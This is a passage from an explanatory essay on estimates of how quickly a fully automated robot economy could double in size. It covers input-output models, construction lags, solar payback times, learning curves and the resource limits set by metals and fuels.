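The tables record dollars, while this kind of growth depends on tonnes and kilowatt-hours, but a price change that applies to every buyer doesn't affect g. If the price of steel doubled, buyers would spend twice as much on the same amount of steel, but each dollar of steel would take half as much ore and power to make, so the two changes would cancel out. Dollar figures are misleading when one entry covers very different goods, or when some buyers pay more than others for the same good.

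The capital figures are a bigger worry, because the official accounts report them for only about 70 groups of industries, and each of the 398 industries gets the average for its group. In the calculation, a chip plant therefore needs only as much capital per dollar of output as the average maker of computers and electronics. Real chip plants need far more, so the calculation cannot settle the dispute over chip supply.

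The accounts also value machines at their current worth, after depreciation. A ten-year-old press may have lost half its value and still stamp as many car doors as when it was new. A new factory has to buy new presses, so expansion probably takes more capital than B suggests. Old presses that still work this well also need replacing less urgently than D implies, which offsets part of the error.

Imports are another weak point. Binder treats the United States as a closed economy, so imported goods get the recipe of whichever American industry makes the most similar things, but ASML's lithography machines have no American equivalent. The model thus assumes that the economy can make everything it needs from the start, which the American economy cannot do.

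To see whether the United States is unusual, Binder repeated the free-labour calculation for 18 members of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, using coarser tables of 45 industries. Germany had the slowest growth rate, 0.39 a year, which doubles the economy in 1.8 years. France's rate was 0.68, which doubles it in about one year. The average was 0.54, the same as for the United States on these tables. Binder left out Ireland, where multinational companies book profits earned elsewhere, and the United Kingdom, whose capital figures look faulty. The comparison would not reveal an error that affects every country's accounts, and it leaves out China, which makes most of the world's humanoid robots.

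None of these problems seems large enough to overturn the result. If the single industry above needed 1.0 units of capital instead of 0.7, its doubling time would rise from 1.1 years to about 1.65. To double as slowly as the world economy, which takes 25 years, it would need 4.6 units, more than six times the original figure. National accounts could easily be off by 50 percent, but a sixfold error is hard to imagine.

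### Construction lags

The construction lag is the time between committing materials to new capital, such as a factory, and that capital starting to produce. A six-month lag makes almost no difference in an economy that grows by 3 percent a year, but it makes a large difference in one that doubles every year.

Suppose that each unit of capital makes a new units a year, and that every new unit needs L years before it can start work. The capital that enters service today was made L years ago, by a smaller stock:

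dK/dt = a × K(t − L)

If the stock grows steadily at the rate g, it was smaller L years ago by the factor e^(−gL). The growth rate must therefore satisfy

g = a × e^(−gL)

Since g appears on both sides, the equation has to be solved by trial and error or by computer. With a lag of six months, it gives these results:

| New capital per unit of capital per year (a) | Doubling time without a lag | Doubling time with a six-month lag |
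|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 10 months | 14 months |
| 1.6 | 5 months | 8.5 months |
| 8 | 1 month | 3.5 months |
| 80 | 3 days | 47 days |

From the first row to the last, factories become a hundred times more productive, but growth becomes only nine times faster. In the last row, the economy grows about 15-fold before a new machine starts work, so the machine adds very little relative to the economy's size by then. Taking logarithms of the equation gives gL = ln(a/g). Once growth is fast, the growth rate therefore rises only roughly logarithmically with productivity, while halving the lag can almost double it.

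In the full model, Binder uses average lags of six months for buildings and one month for equipment. The average lag is about half the construction time, because builders commit materials gradually until the plant opens. A six-month lag therefore corresponds to a factory that takes a year to build. Most factories take one to two years, although Tesla's Shanghai factory took 168 days. Binder thinks robot crews working day and night could finish in three to six months.

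With these lags, and an allowance for ore and fuel becoming harder to extract, the economy would grow at a rate of 0.59 a year at emergency plant use, doubling every 14 months. With plants running 168 hours a week, the rate would be 0.95 and the doubling time 9 months. At today's level of plant use, the rate would be 0.45 and the doubling time 18 months. Growth would still be rapid with much longer lags. With two years for buildings and six months for equipment, and no allowance for depletion, the rate at emergency plant use would be 0.46.

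A more detailed version of the calculation, which gives each industry its own lag, produces a similar figure of 0.68 a year, compared with 0.63 for the simpler version. It counts production time but leaves out the time buyers spend in a queue. A large power transformer, for example, takes about three months to build, but customers may wait years for one. As with chip plants, this assumption suits later doublings better than the first few, when buyers would still face queues.

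### The first doubling

The second part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* estimates how long today's economy would take to reach the fastest-growing mix of industries. It begins with a simple case. Investors put a share s of the existing economy's output into a separate robot industry each year, and that industry reinvests everything it makes at the rate g. If the industry needs v units of capital for each unit of yearly output, it matches the size of the old economy after

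T = (1/g) × ln(1 + gv/s) years.

The United States now puts about 13 percent of its output into buildings, equipment and housing. If all of that went to the robot industry, total output would double in about five years. If only 0.1 percent of output did, doubling would take about twelve years. The difference is only seven years because the robot industry soon provides most of its own capital.

The main model follows 71 groups of industries, because using 398 would make the calculation impractically slow. A planner decides how much of each industry's capacity to use and where to install new capital, while people keep consuming what they do today. The planner's final goal matters fairly little because of the turnpike theorem, a result from growth theory. Whether the planner wants electricity or shoes in the distant future, the best plan is to build up the fastest-growing mix of industries first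 and switch to the desired product near the end.

Machinery and metal production double within months, because they start out very small compared with what rapid growth demands. Energy takes longest of the industries that matter most for growth. It is already a large part of the economy, so there is less spare capacity to redirect, and power plants need a lot of capital. Binder uses the output of utilities as the best single measure of the economy's size. Without construction lags, it grows as follows:

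| Utility output compared with today | Actual plant use | Emergency plant use |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 4.3 years | 2.4 years |
| 4 times | 6.2 years | 3.8 years |
| 8 times | 7.7 years | 4.9 years |

Realistic lags raise the 2.4 years to about four. If society also saves only half of its output, the first doubling takes 4.3 years with a half-year lag, and the second takes another 2.3 years. Tearing down existing buildings and machines for reuse would shorten this by a few months at most. The United States has about $50 trillion of fixed assets, but people are using most of them, and houses would contribute little to building a steel mill.

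In Binder's model, the number of robots grows from almost none to over 20 million in about four years, and to hundreds of millions by year eight. Binder considers this comparable with Epoch AI's study of robot suppliers and cites a range of 5 to 15 million humanoids a year by 2030. Denain and Rivière's main scenario has only 1.5 to 3 million, which suggests the model's early robots arrive too quickly. Part of the difference may be that Binder's robots need not be humanoid, and simpler machines need fewer of the scarce gearboxes.

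Four years is better read as a fast case than as a central forecast. The model's planner knows every future requirement from the first day and never builds the wrong factory, so the result is the shortest time the model's assumptions allow. A real economy would have to rely on prices. Binder expects investors to outbid everyone else for machinery and construction workers, which would at first make physical goods more expensive and might draw more people into factories. Some investors would hesitate and others would build too much. But the economy might already have moved a long way towards robots and heavy industry by the time automation is complete, which would shorten the time needed.

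### Production methods chosen for robots

Input-output tables treat each industry's mix of inputs as fixed, but companies chose those mixes when labour was expensive and capital relatively cheap. Binder argues that these mixes suit a robot economy poorly and that letting them change would speed up growth considerably. The third part of the series estimates by how much. *The AI Industrial Explosion* later explains that this estimate considers only methods that industry uses now or has used at scale in the past. All the figures assume emergency levels of plant use and include the cost of robots and computing.

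The safest change is to remove what exists only for human workers, such as offices, payroll departments, car parks and truck cabs, since few people would dispute that robots don't need them. This alone raises growth from 0.68 to 0.88 a year, which shortens the doubling time to about nine and a half months. Some of the cuts are guesses, including a uniform 10 percent off factory buildings and vehicles.

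Better management adds a little more. In a typical manufacturing industry, a plant at the 90th percentile produces about 50 percent more than the average plant from the same inputs. Binder assumes that AI could close a third of that gap, with half of the improvement saving capital and materials and the other half saving labour, which hardly matters once labour is cheap.

Companies could also build cheaper machines that wear out sooner. An economy that doubles every year grows about a billionfold in 30 years, so a machine that lasts that long does almost all of its work when it is a negligible part of the economy. A machine that costs less and lasts five years would be the better choice. How far engineers could take this is very uncertain. The AI model Claude estimated the limit for each type of capital, but those estimates are not based on measurements of how far designs can be cut back.

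Finally, industries could use more labour and less equipment, since robots and computers would do a worker's job for about 8 percent of the present wage. This step goes far beyond the evidence, because economists have measured how companies respond to small changes in wages, but nobody has seen wages fall by 92 percent. With all four changes, the growth rate reaches about 1.3 to 1.4 a year and the doubling time falls to about six months.

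Old production methods offer some evidence that does not depend on this extrapolation. The United States has published input-output tables since 1947, and the free-labour growth rate calculated from them has more than halved since then. Over those decades, manufacturers replaced workers with machinery, which raised output per worker but also the capital used per unit of output. An old steel mill with fifty workers and simple equipment might suit a robot economy better than a modern one with five workers and far more machinery.

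Binder therefore let the model choose the best recipe for each product from any of five different years between 1947 and 2017. Robots and computers always use the 2017 recipe, and a product made the 1947 way must also use 1947 construction and 1947 business services. Only 97 of the 398 industries make products similar enough across those years to compare. Some of these products, such as electricity, have clear physical units. Others have to be compared by inflation-adjusted sales, which is much less reliable because a dollar's worth of machinery in 1987 and in 2017 may not do the same job.

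Using only the products with the clearest physical units and removing the costs of human workers gives a growth rate of 1.12 a year, or a doubling time of about seven and a half months. Including all 97 industries and assuming better management and shorter-lived capital raises the rate to 1.69 to 1.84, a doubling time of less than five months. Binder's central range is 1 to 2 a year, which means doubling every four to eight months. The slower end of that range has reasonable support, but the faster end depends on the inflation adjustments and on Claude's guesses about how flimsy a machine can be.

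### Other estimates, and the assumption they share

Several researchers estimate an initial doubling time of around a year. Binder says the input-output result broadly agrees with other estimates, including those by Davidson and Hadshar at Forethought and by Epoch AI.

| Source | Main assumption | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Hanson | Machines do all the work, and computers keep halving in price every two years | 18 months |
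| Shulman | Robots outnumber human workers | Under a year at first, then months |
| Forethought and Epoch AI | Full automation | Around a year, by Binder's account |
| Binder | Today's production methods | 9 to 14 months |
| Binder | Methods chosen for robots | 4 to 8 months |

Hanson's and Binder's figures are close largely by coincidence, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. Hanson's figure depends mostly on falling computer prices, whereas Binder holds technology fixed and gets fast growth from copying alone.

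Current robot production figures are not enough to choose between them. Denain and Rivière find that production of all types of robot has been doubling about every three years on average, while humanoid production doubled every six months between 2022 and 2025, from a very low base. These are growth rates of single products, and their makers can draw workers, metal and electricity from a much larger economy. An economy that has to double as a whole has no such outside supply.

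All the estimates in the table also assume that machines have already taken over the work. After Moorhouse (2026) interviewed Binder about the series in *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?*, a reader who reposted the interview objected that the analysis shows an industrial explosion is possible but gives very little indication of how likely it is. That is a fair description. Binder replies to economists who expect AI to add only a few percentage points to growth that they are in effect predicting that full automation will not happen. This seems right about the physical capacity to grow, since anyone who accepts full automation but thinks physical production could not grow faster than a few percent a year would have to find a very large error in the figures for capital.

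Full automation here means that robots do every essential job in manufacturing, construction, mining and power supply. Fast growth does not require them to replace doctors, lawyers or babysitters. The calculation does not apply to the years when robots can do only 80 or 95 percent of factory work, because people must still do the rest. The number of those years could easily affect the date of the first doubling more than anything in the input-output tables.

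## How much faster better technology could make it

A solar-powered economy cannot grow faster than its panels can supply the energy to make more panels. Engineers describe this limit with the energy payback time, which is how long an energy source must run to produce the energy that went into making it. A panel that takes 100 megajoules to make and delivers 10 megajoules a day has a payback time of ten days. If the economy put all its power into new panels, its capacity would grow by a tenth each day. For any payback time T, the growth rate obeys

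g ≤ 1 / T

and the doubling time is at least 0.69T, or about a week in this example. Doubling takes less than the full payback time because new panels help to make others as soon as they are in the sun.

In *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 4 Cheap Power*, Binder estimates that the payback time is about 1.6 years with methods that industry has already used at scale, but could be about ten days with a system designed for fast copying.

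### Solar power as it is now

The 1.6-year figure comes from the same input-output tables as before. In an economy that runs on solar power, electricity generation is by far the slowest industry to copy. The next slowest industry that Binder lists is machine tool manufacturing, with a payback time of only about 29 days. An automated economy that burned fossil fuels could double in about seven months, before construction delays, but Binder finds that the same economy would need 17 months if it ran on solar power. In an August 2026 article that keeps today's production methods, Binder puts the doubling time of a solar economy closer to two years than one.

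Published payback times are often shorter. Fraunhofer ISE's *Photovoltaics Report* (2026), from a German solar research institute, gives about one year, depending on location. An earlier edition, covered in pv magazine's *India offers fastest energy payback for rooftop PV* (2021), gave 0.44 years for a rooftop system in India and 1.42 years for the same system in Canada. Published times are shorter partly because the usual convention credits a panel with all the heat a power station would need to generate the same electricity, while Binder counts only the electricity.

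One reader of Forethought's note on the industrial explosion argued that solar panels' payback times of one to four years put a hard limit on how fast a solar-powered factory could copy itself. Another replied that this limit applies to current panels but is not a physical law, since plants such as duckweed can double in a day or two. The first reader mostly agreed, but added that panels made with much less material might not survive a windstorm.

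Solar panel manufacturers cut their silicon use from about 16 grams per watt of capacity in 2004 to about 2 grams in 2024, according to Fraunhofer ISE. Binder's design takes this reduction much further than any manufacturer has.

### A solar grid designed to be copied

Using less material is the main way to shorten the payback time, because it is hard to make each kilogram with much less energy. The best iron and aluminium plants already use only about twice the thermodynamic minimum energy, and that ratio has barely changed in decades.

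Binder's panel is a plastic film that machines roll out over the ground and fasten with steel staples. It weighs about 100 grams per square metre, compared with around 11 kilograms for an ordinary glass panel. The light-absorbing layers are perovskites, a family of crystals that absorb light so strongly that half a micrometre is enough, compared with about 140 micrometres for the silicon wafer in a current panel. The film has two such layers, one for visible light and one for infrared. At a sunny site it would average 40 watts per square metre over day and night, and would generate as much energy as it took to make in less than two days.

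The panels can be this thin partly because they only have to last a year. Most of an ordinary panel's mass is there to protect it for 25 years outdoors, which is of little use in a fast-growing economy. If the number of panels doubled every month, only about one in 4,000 would be more than a year old. Even after growth stopped, replacing a system with a payback time of ten days every year would take only about 3 percent of its output.

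A usable power supply also needs wires and storage. Binder's main case includes overnight storage and a 1,000-kilometre transmission line. Its payback time is 10.4 days, of which the panels account for about 1.8 days, storage for 2.0, and cables, converters, transmission lines and towers for 6.6. Transmission distance therefore affects the payback time more than the panels do. With storage but no long-distance line, the payback time is 4.3 days, and with a 3,000-kilometre line it is 28 days.

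The storage consists of iron-air batteries, which turn iron ore into iron as they charge and let it rust as they discharge. They return only about 55 percent of the energy put in, but the ore takes almost no energy to produce. On a long power line they save energy overall, because without storage the line would stand idle at night and carry a large peak at noon, so it would need about 2.5 times as much conductor.

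Nobody has built such a system, and two of its parts are unproven. Perovskite cells of this type have reached 28 percent efficiency in the laboratory, but manufacturers have not yet produced them at scale, and Binder's design needs them to last a year outdoors. The battery catalyst has run for only hundreds of hours, but it matters less, because simpler catalysts would lower the battery's efficiency only to about 50 percent. Lower perovskite efficiency would also matter little, since doubling the film area would add only about two days to the payback time. But if no thin absorber can survive a year of rain and heat, the design loses its main advantage.

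Binder developed the design with the AI model Claude and warns against taking the precise figures too seriously. However, the energy needed to build the grid is spread over many materials, so an error in the estimate for any one of them would not change the total much. The claim that a grid could physically generate that much energy in a few weeks seems well supported, though a real grid might easily need two or three times as much material as this design.

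### Adding the factories

The 10.4 days cover the energy used to make the grid, but not the energy used to build the smelters and factories that produce it. In a slow-growing economy this hardly matters, because the energy used to build a smelter is spread over decades of production. In a fast-growing economy, most smelters are new. If capital grows at the rate g, its average age is 1/g, so at 5 percent a day the average smelter has been working for only 20 days.

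The largest item in Binder's calculation is the aluminium smelting cell. Building one takes 2.6 terajoules, and making a year's worth of aluminium in it takes about 62 terajoules. The cell must therefore run for about 16 days to use as much energy as it took to build. Smelting accounts for about 3 of the 10.4 days of direct payback. Multiplying 3 days by 16 days gives roughly 46 days squared, the cell's contribution to a capital term, S. Adding the contributions of all the processes gives S = 154 days squared.

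The full payback time is then T + gS. It rises with the growth rate, because faster growth leaves the factories less time to spread their costs. Since g cannot exceed one over the payback time, the fastest possible growth satisfies

Sg² + Tg = 1

With T = 10.4 and S = 154, g is 0.054 per day and the doubling time is 13 days. If building the factories took no resources, the doubling time would be 7 days.

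Binder asked Claude to design the lightest plant that could do each job for a year. For the same throughput, most of today's plants take one to six times as much energy to build as these designs. Today's transport vehicles take 19 times as much, largely because Binder assumes the new ones run around the clock. If the capital requirements were those of today's economy, the doubling time would be 32 days, so most of the improvement over present solar power does not depend on lighter factories.

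### Delays

Materials also spend time in furnaces, on trains and in half-built plants. If each step is next door to the one before, the average delay between using energy and getting the first power from a new panel is only two or three days, much of it spent waiting for sunrise. Binder allows longer for the plants, two to three weeks for most and up to five for aluminium cells and porcelain kilns, which must heat up slowly so that their linings do not crack.

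| Design | Direct payback | Doubling time with factories | Doubling time with factories and building delays |
|---|---|---|---|
| No storage, power used on site | 1.7 days | 6.7 days | 9.2 days |
| Storage, power used on site | 4.3 days | 7.3 days | 10 days |
| Storage, 1,000 km line | 10.4 days | 13 days | 16 days |
| No storage, 1,000 km line | 12.3 days | 19 days | 23 days |

Transport and waiting between steps lengthen these times further. Binder finds that all four designs have a shortest possible doubling time of between about ten days and a month, even with a delay of up to 12 days at every link in the supply chain.

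The construction times are the boldest assumption in this estimate. If every plant in the third row took 168 days to build, like Tesla's Shanghai factory, and used its construction energy evenly over that period, the doubling time would be about a month instead of 16 days. If the plants were also as heavy as today's, it would be roughly two months. That would still be many times faster than solar power can expand with present methods.

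### Why the whole economy would be slower

These limits apply only to the energy supply. A grid that could double in two weeks would not help much if robots or chips took a year to double. Binder expects mining and smelting to keep up, but considers vehicles, robots and chips more likely to hold growth back, because their supply chains are longer and harder to analyse from physical principles. One item in the solar calculation gives some support to this view. A plant that makes silicon power switches must run for about 150 days before the energy passing through it matches the energy used to build it, nearly ten times as long as an aluminium cell.

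The whole economy can also grow much more slowly than the limit for a single industry would allow. In the fossil-fuelled version of the model, oil and gas extraction has the longest payback time of any industry, but that alone would still allow a doubling every 28 days. The whole economy takes seven months to double because it has to expand all its industries at once and they use one another's output. Binder finds that even if energy were free, doubling would still take about five and a half months. Cheap solar power could therefore make a solar economy grow perhaps three times faster than it would with today's panels. Doubling in weeks would require comparable improvements in almost everything else.

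### Learning curves

Such improvements would probably come as production grew. Binder argues that within a few doublings, AI minds would greatly outnumber human ones, and an estimate that holds technology fixed would stop being useful. The usual way to estimate the gain is a learning curve, which shows how much a product's cost falls each time total production doubles. Todd's forecast for humanoid robots used a fall of 20 percent per doubling, which would halve the cost in about three doublings. According to Fraunhofer ISE, solar module prices have fallen by 26.7 percent per doubling, which halves them in a little over two doublings.

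If robots and the equipment that makes them became twice as easy to build, the same industry could build twice as many in a year, and its growth rate would double. Davidson and Hadshar found no trustworthy learning curve for robots, so they collected estimates for other products. Hardware industries needed 1 to 2.5 doublings to halve their costs, energy industries 2 to 10, and the economy as a whole about 3. Forethought guesses from these estimates that the number of robots will double one to five times before their growth rate doubles.

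This guess makes a large difference to the total time. Suppose the first doubling takes a time T and each later one takes a fraction r of the time before it. An endless series of doublings would then take

T + rT + r²T + … = T / (1 − r)

which is finite whenever r is less than 1. If the growth rate doubles after every n doublings, r is 2^(−1/n). With a first doubling of one year, the results are:

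| Doublings before the growth rate doubles (n) | r | First ten doublings | Length of the tenth | Endless doublings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 2.0 years | 17 hours | 2 years |
| 3 | 0.79 | 4.4 years | 6.5 weeks | 4.8 years |
| 5 | 0.87 | 5.8 years | 15 weeks | 7.7 years |
| Growth never speeds up | 1 | 10 years | 1 year | Never ends |

No physical industry can double an infinite number of times in a finite period, so the doublings must eventually stop getting shorter. If the shortest possible doubling time were two weeks, the case in the first row would reach that limit after five doublings, while the other two would not reach it within the first ten.

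Delays would weaken the acceleration well before then, because making factories twice as productive no longer doubles the growth rate if construction time stays fixed. A reader of Forethought's note gave the example of mines, which take more than a decade to explore and assess, almost two years to plan, and 2.6 years to build. One author replied that an economy doubling every year could build eight times as many mines in each three-year cycle. That works for yearly doublings, but an economy doubling every month would need about 70 billion times as many, because it would double 36 times in three years. An economy that doubles in months therefore has to open mines in months too, whatever robots cost.

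Forethought also estimated how fast robots would be doubling by the time they filled the Earth. Five percent of the sunlight that reaches the planet could power 10^14 humanoids at 100 watts each, a billion times as many as factories had made when Davidson and Hadshar wrote. If the doubling time starts at one year, it falls to a few hours in their middle estimate and a few days in their conservative one. Their fastest estimate is under a second, which mainly shows how unreliable a learning curve can be when extended this far.

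Even the conservative figure is based on robots alone. A billionfold increase is about 30 doublings, which is possible because so few humanoids exist today, but the mines, smelters and power plants that supply them start from a much larger base. Human energy use would reach the same 5 percent of sunlight after only nine doublings. At that point the doubling time is 6.5 weeks if n is 3 and 15 weeks if n is 5, as the table shows. Forethought acknowledges that another type of capital with a slower learning curve could hold robots back. This seems likely given how long people have been making steel and electricity, so doubling times of weeks to months are a better guess than days.

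Learning curves also measure cost in money, whereas the growth of a self-copying industry depends on how much machinery it takes to make more machinery. The two can move in opposite directions, as they did when American manufacturers cut costs by replacing workers with equipment. A robot economy would instead have a strong incentive to save equipment, but we cannot infer from past learning curves how quickly it would do so.

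Very capable AI might learn faster from the same amount of production. In the comments on Forethought's note, one reader argued that superintelligent AI should have a steeper learning curve than people, but one of the authors expected a single jump instead. If AI learned ten times as much from each robot, it would need only 10 billion robots to reach the doubling time that people would reach with 100 billion, and would then continue along the same curve. With n equal to 3, this one-time jump would roughly halve the doubling time.

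The reader answered with the example of a rope bridge. Modern engineers can build one that works on the first attempt because they understand the physics, while earlier builders might have failed a thousand times first. The author accepted that better methods could produce very large gains like this, perhaps spread over many doublings. Better theory would probably help most with new designs such as the thin-film grid, where most possible improvements are still untried. It would help much less with smelting iron, where the best plants are already close to the physical minimum.

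### Comparisons with living things

Many forecasts of very fast growth rely on comparisons with biology. Shulman told 80,000 Hours that some complex organisms copy themselves in days, so a few months could be a conservative estimate for a machine economy. Forethought prefers to compare robots with animals that have brains rather than with bacteria, which can double in hours but may be too simple to build an economy. Fruit fly populations can double in days under ideal conditions, and rat populations in about six weeks. Davidson and Hadshar took doubling times of days or weeks as the upper limit on how fast robots could multiply.

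A reader objected that evolution's best result should be a lower bound, since nobody would treat a cheetah's speed as the limit for a vehicle. One author agreed that "upper bound" was the wrong term, but said the true limit could lie on either side. Engineers might do better than evolution, or anything as simple as a fruit fly might be unable to rebuild an industrial economy. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) gives one reason to expect engineers to do better. Organisms can't evolve to make a large sacrifice now for infrastructure that will let later organisms copy themselves faster, whereas people can spend years building a chip plant before it produces anything.

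Epoch AI accepts that organisms prove physical things can double very quickly, but calls the analogy weak evidence on its own because it invites what it calls "reference class tennis". One side can cite the fruit fly and the other the elephant, and the comparison doesn't show which one a robot factory resembles.

The comparison with fruit flies looks weaker when we consider closure, because the flies live on sugar and protein that other organisms have already made, much as von Neumann's machine relied on a supply of finished parts. Their doubling time leaves out the time it took to grow the fruit. Algae and duckweed are a fairer comparison, since they build themselves from sunlight, water, air and dissolved minerals. The fastest algae double every couple of hours. But they cannot generate electricity, hold a large rigid shape or send energy over long distances, and Binder concludes that nothing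 like them could power a real economy. No known organism both makes everything it needs from raw materials and builds the range of things that industry builds.

Food is also a problem for a more ambitious proposal in the comments on Forethought's note, which is to breed engineered insects and merge them into large biological robots, as a caterpillar's tissues rearrange themselves into a butterfly. Starting with 1,000 insects of one milligram each and doubling every two days, they would have enough mass for 10 billion robots of 100 kilograms after 100 days. The arithmetic is correct, but the last doubling would add half a billion tonnes of insects in two days, while the world harvests only about 3 billion tonnes of grain a year. Another reader doubted that anything short of superintelligence could design such creatures, and one of the note's authors pointed out that no known metamorphosis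 combines many animals into one.

### Smaller machines and nanotechnology

Biology supports the general principle that small things tend to copy themselves faster than large ones, and there is a simple mechanical reason for this. *Affordable, Rapid Bootstrapping of the Space Industry and Solar System Civilization* (2016) models an industry that makes its parts with 3D printers. Once there are many printers, the copying time approaches the mass of one printer divided by the mass it can print per hour. A one-tonne printer that produces a kilogram an hour needs 1,000 hours, or about six weeks, to print its own weight.

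Shrinking the printer to a tenth of its length, width and height cuts its mass to a thousandth. If the printing head still moves at the same speed, it lays down a strip a tenth as wide and a tenth as thick, so its output falls only to a hundredth. The smaller printer can therefore print its own weight ten times as fast.

This advantage does not apply to every part of industry. A small furnace loses heat faster relative to its contents than a large one, which is one reason steel mills are big. Chemical reactions and crystal growth do not speed up just because the container is smaller. Large products also still have to be assembled from all the small pieces. Smaller machines could speed up machining and assembly considerably, but industry would still depend on some large plants.

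Forethought expects nanotechnology to bring the fastest growth, with doubling times of days or weeks. Binder leaves it out of the main calculation as speculative but considers how far the same energy limits would apply. Nanotechnological batteries would still store energy in chemical bonds and nanotechnological wires would still have resistance, so a system that had to store power overnight and send it across a country would still take weeks to double. The thickness of the panel would become the main limit only if each machine used sunlight where it fell, with no storage or long power lines. In that case, Binder cannot rule out energy production doubling in several days.

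Such an industry would have to spread over a wide area, but growth on this scale requires many things that need a lot of power in one place. At 40 watts per square metre, a site that uses one gigawatt needs 25 square kilometres of panels, along with cables to collect their output and batteries to keep the site running at night.

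## How far growth could go on Earth

A short doubling time matters little if industry runs out of something essential after two or three doublings. On Earth, oil, rich copper ore and a few rarer elements would run short at about that point, but industry has substitutes for most of their uses. Land for solar panels and the planet's capacity to shed heat would last several doublings longer but are much harder to replace.

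### Metals

Miners generally take the best deposits first, and poorer ore means crushing more rock to get the same amount of metal. A typical copper ore today contains about 0.5 percent copper, so a mine has to crush about 200 tonnes of rock for each tonne of metal. At half that grade it has to crush 400 tonnes, which takes about twice as many trucks and mills and twice as much electricity. Smelting costs stay the same, because the mill delivers a concentrate of about 30 percent copper whatever the ore's grade.

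*The AI Industrial Explosion* therefore assumes that halving the ore grade doubles the energy and capital a mine needs per tonne of metal. Measured increases in energy use have been both smaller and larger than this. Across 34 metals, halving the grade raised the energy used in the whole chain, including smelting, by only about half. In mining and milling alone, energy use more than doubled, because poorer ore usually needs finer grinding.

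Nearly all the copper ever mined, about 800 million tonnes, is still in use. Doubling the economy's buildings and machines would take roughly as much again, and Binder estimates how far this would lower the grade of ore being mined.

| Size of the economy | Copper content of the poorest ore in use | Mining capital per tonne of copper, compared with today |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times today's | 0.37 percent | 1.4 times |
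| 5 times | 0.25 percent | 2.0 times |
| 10 times | 0.15 percent | 3.3 times |

The last row comes close to what geologists call the mineralogical barrier. Skinner argued in 1976 that scarce metals such as copper, nickel and zinc occur in two forms, with little in between. In rock with more than about 0.1 percent copper, the metal forms separate mineral grains, which a mill can crush free and float off. In ordinary rock, single copper atoms sit inside silicate crystals, and extracting them would require breaking down all of the rock chemically, which would take an estimated 100 to 1,000 times as much energy.

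Binder warns that smooth extrapolation probably fails once the economy is ten times its current size, and copper supplies suggest it may fail a little sooner. After three doublings, at eight times its current size, an economy that used copper as ours does would need another 5.6 billion tonnes. Geologists estimate that all remaining resources, including undiscovered deposits, total 5 to 6 billion tonnes. By then, industry would have to be using much less copper in each machine.

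A shortage of copper probably wouldn't stop growth, because aluminium can replace copper in most electrical uses. An aluminium cable needs 1.6 times the cross-section to carry the same current but weighs half as much, and most overhead power lines already use it. Motors and transformers with aluminium windings are about 1.3 times as large as those with copper. Aluminium makes up 8 percent of the Earth's crust, so ore is not a constraint, but smelting a tonne takes about 15 megawatt-hours of electricity, so replacing copper with aluminium would increase the demand for power.

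Iron, the main metal of a fast-growing economy, hardly has this problem. Its ores contain 30 to 65 percent iron, so the worst are about half as rich as the best. Mines at ten times today's scale would therefore need at most 1.4 times as much capital per tonne. Iron also has no barrier below ore grade, because it is common in ordinary rock.

Supplies of some minor metals would be harder to expand than copper's. In an economy ten times as large, nickel mines would need about four times as much capital per tonne, and dysprosium and iridium mines about seven times. Dysprosium, which is used in magnets that must work at high temperatures, occurs mixed with other rare earths, so miners would also have to dig up 50 to 100 times its mass in elements that few buyers want. The world produces only seven or eight tonnes of iridium a year, for uses that include one type of hydrogen plant. Another type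 of hydrogen plant needs no iridium, but magnets without rare earths are much weaker.

In Binder's model, rising metal costs slow growth very little. Realistic cost increases for every metal lower the growth rate at emergency plant use from 0.79 a year to 0.77. Even if copper, nickel, lead and zinc mines needed 20 times as much capital, the rate would be 0.75. Mining makes up only about 4 percent of the supply chain behind new capital, so a large increase in its cost raises the total cost only slightly. This reasoning works as long as a shortage shows up as a higher cost. It doesn't cover rock below the barrier, and the estimates for individual metals stop once the economy has grown tenfold, which is only 3.3 doublings.

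Arndt and Philibert (2025), writing for the French institute IFRI, think fears of depletion are overstated. Better methods have let mining companies work poorer ore without using much more energy, and copper reserves have kept growing. But at Chile's copper mines, ore grades fell by a quarter between 2003 and 2013 and energy use rose by 46 percent. Some of that rise may reflect higher output. Mining engineers also had more than a century to adapt as copper grades fell from about 2 percent in 1900 to 0.5 percent. If the economy doubled every year, a similar fall would take three or four years, so AI would have to improve mining far faster than people ever have.

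### Fuels

Unlike metal, which stays in use, most fuel is gone once it is burned. People have extracted about 1.57 trillion barrels of oil, and about 1.5 trillion recoverable barrels remain. Binder estimates that a third of the oil extracted so far, about 500 billion barrels, went into building the capital that exists today. At that rate, quadrupling the capital stock would take another 1.5 trillion barrels, which is all the recoverable oil that remains, leaving none for driving or flying. Even a single doubling would take 700 billion to 1 trillion barrels, including oil for the transport and chemicals needed along the way.

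Natural gas would last until the economy was eight to ten times its present size, and coal would last longer. Some plants already turn coal or gas into liquid fuel commercially. Industry would therefore still have fossil fuels to use after two doublings, but burning coal on that scale would be catastrophic for the climate.

The alternative is to run nearly everything on electricity. Motors waste much less energy than engines, and Binder assumes that one unit of electricity can replace three of fuel, so electricity demand rises by only 42 percent. But solar and nuclear plants take more capital to build than fossil plants of the same output, so the economy copies itself more slowly. The growth rates below again assume emergency plant use and leave out construction delays.

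| Energy source | Growth rate per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Fossil fuels as now | 0.79 | 10.5 months |
| Fossil fuels, with oil and gas extraction five times as costly | 0.58 | 14 months |
| Nuclear, at projected 2030 costs | 0.50 | 17 months |
| Solar with four hours of batteries, at projected 2030 costs | 0.45 | 18 months |

Switching away from fossil fuels thus adds about six to eight months to each doubling. The delay is probably longer for solar, since four hours of battery storage can't power a factory all night. There would be no extra time if someone could build the thin-film grid that doubles in weeks.

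### Materials and land for solar power

Binder also calculated how much of each element that thin-film grid would contain at four sizes. They range from 18 terawatts, about humanity's current energy use, to 6 petawatts (6,000 terawatts), which would cover all the land on Earth. Reserves are what miners could profitably extract now, and resources also include deposits that may become worth mining later. All amounts are in millions of tonnes.

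| Element | 18 TW | 100 TW | 1 PW | 6 PW | Reserves | Resources |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caesium | 0.06 | 0.31 | 3.1 | 18 | 0.19 at most | No estimate |
| Iodine | 1.6 | 9.1 | 91 | 541 | 6.3 | At least 90,000 |
| Tin | 0.22 | 1.2 | 12 | 74 | 6.0 | No estimate |
| Nickel | 4.7 | 26 | 259 | 1,546 | 140 | At least 350 |
| Copper | 16 | 88 | 884 | 5,269 | 980 | 1,500 |
| Iron | 495 | 2,751 | 27,512 | 163,971 | 87,000 | At least 260,000 |

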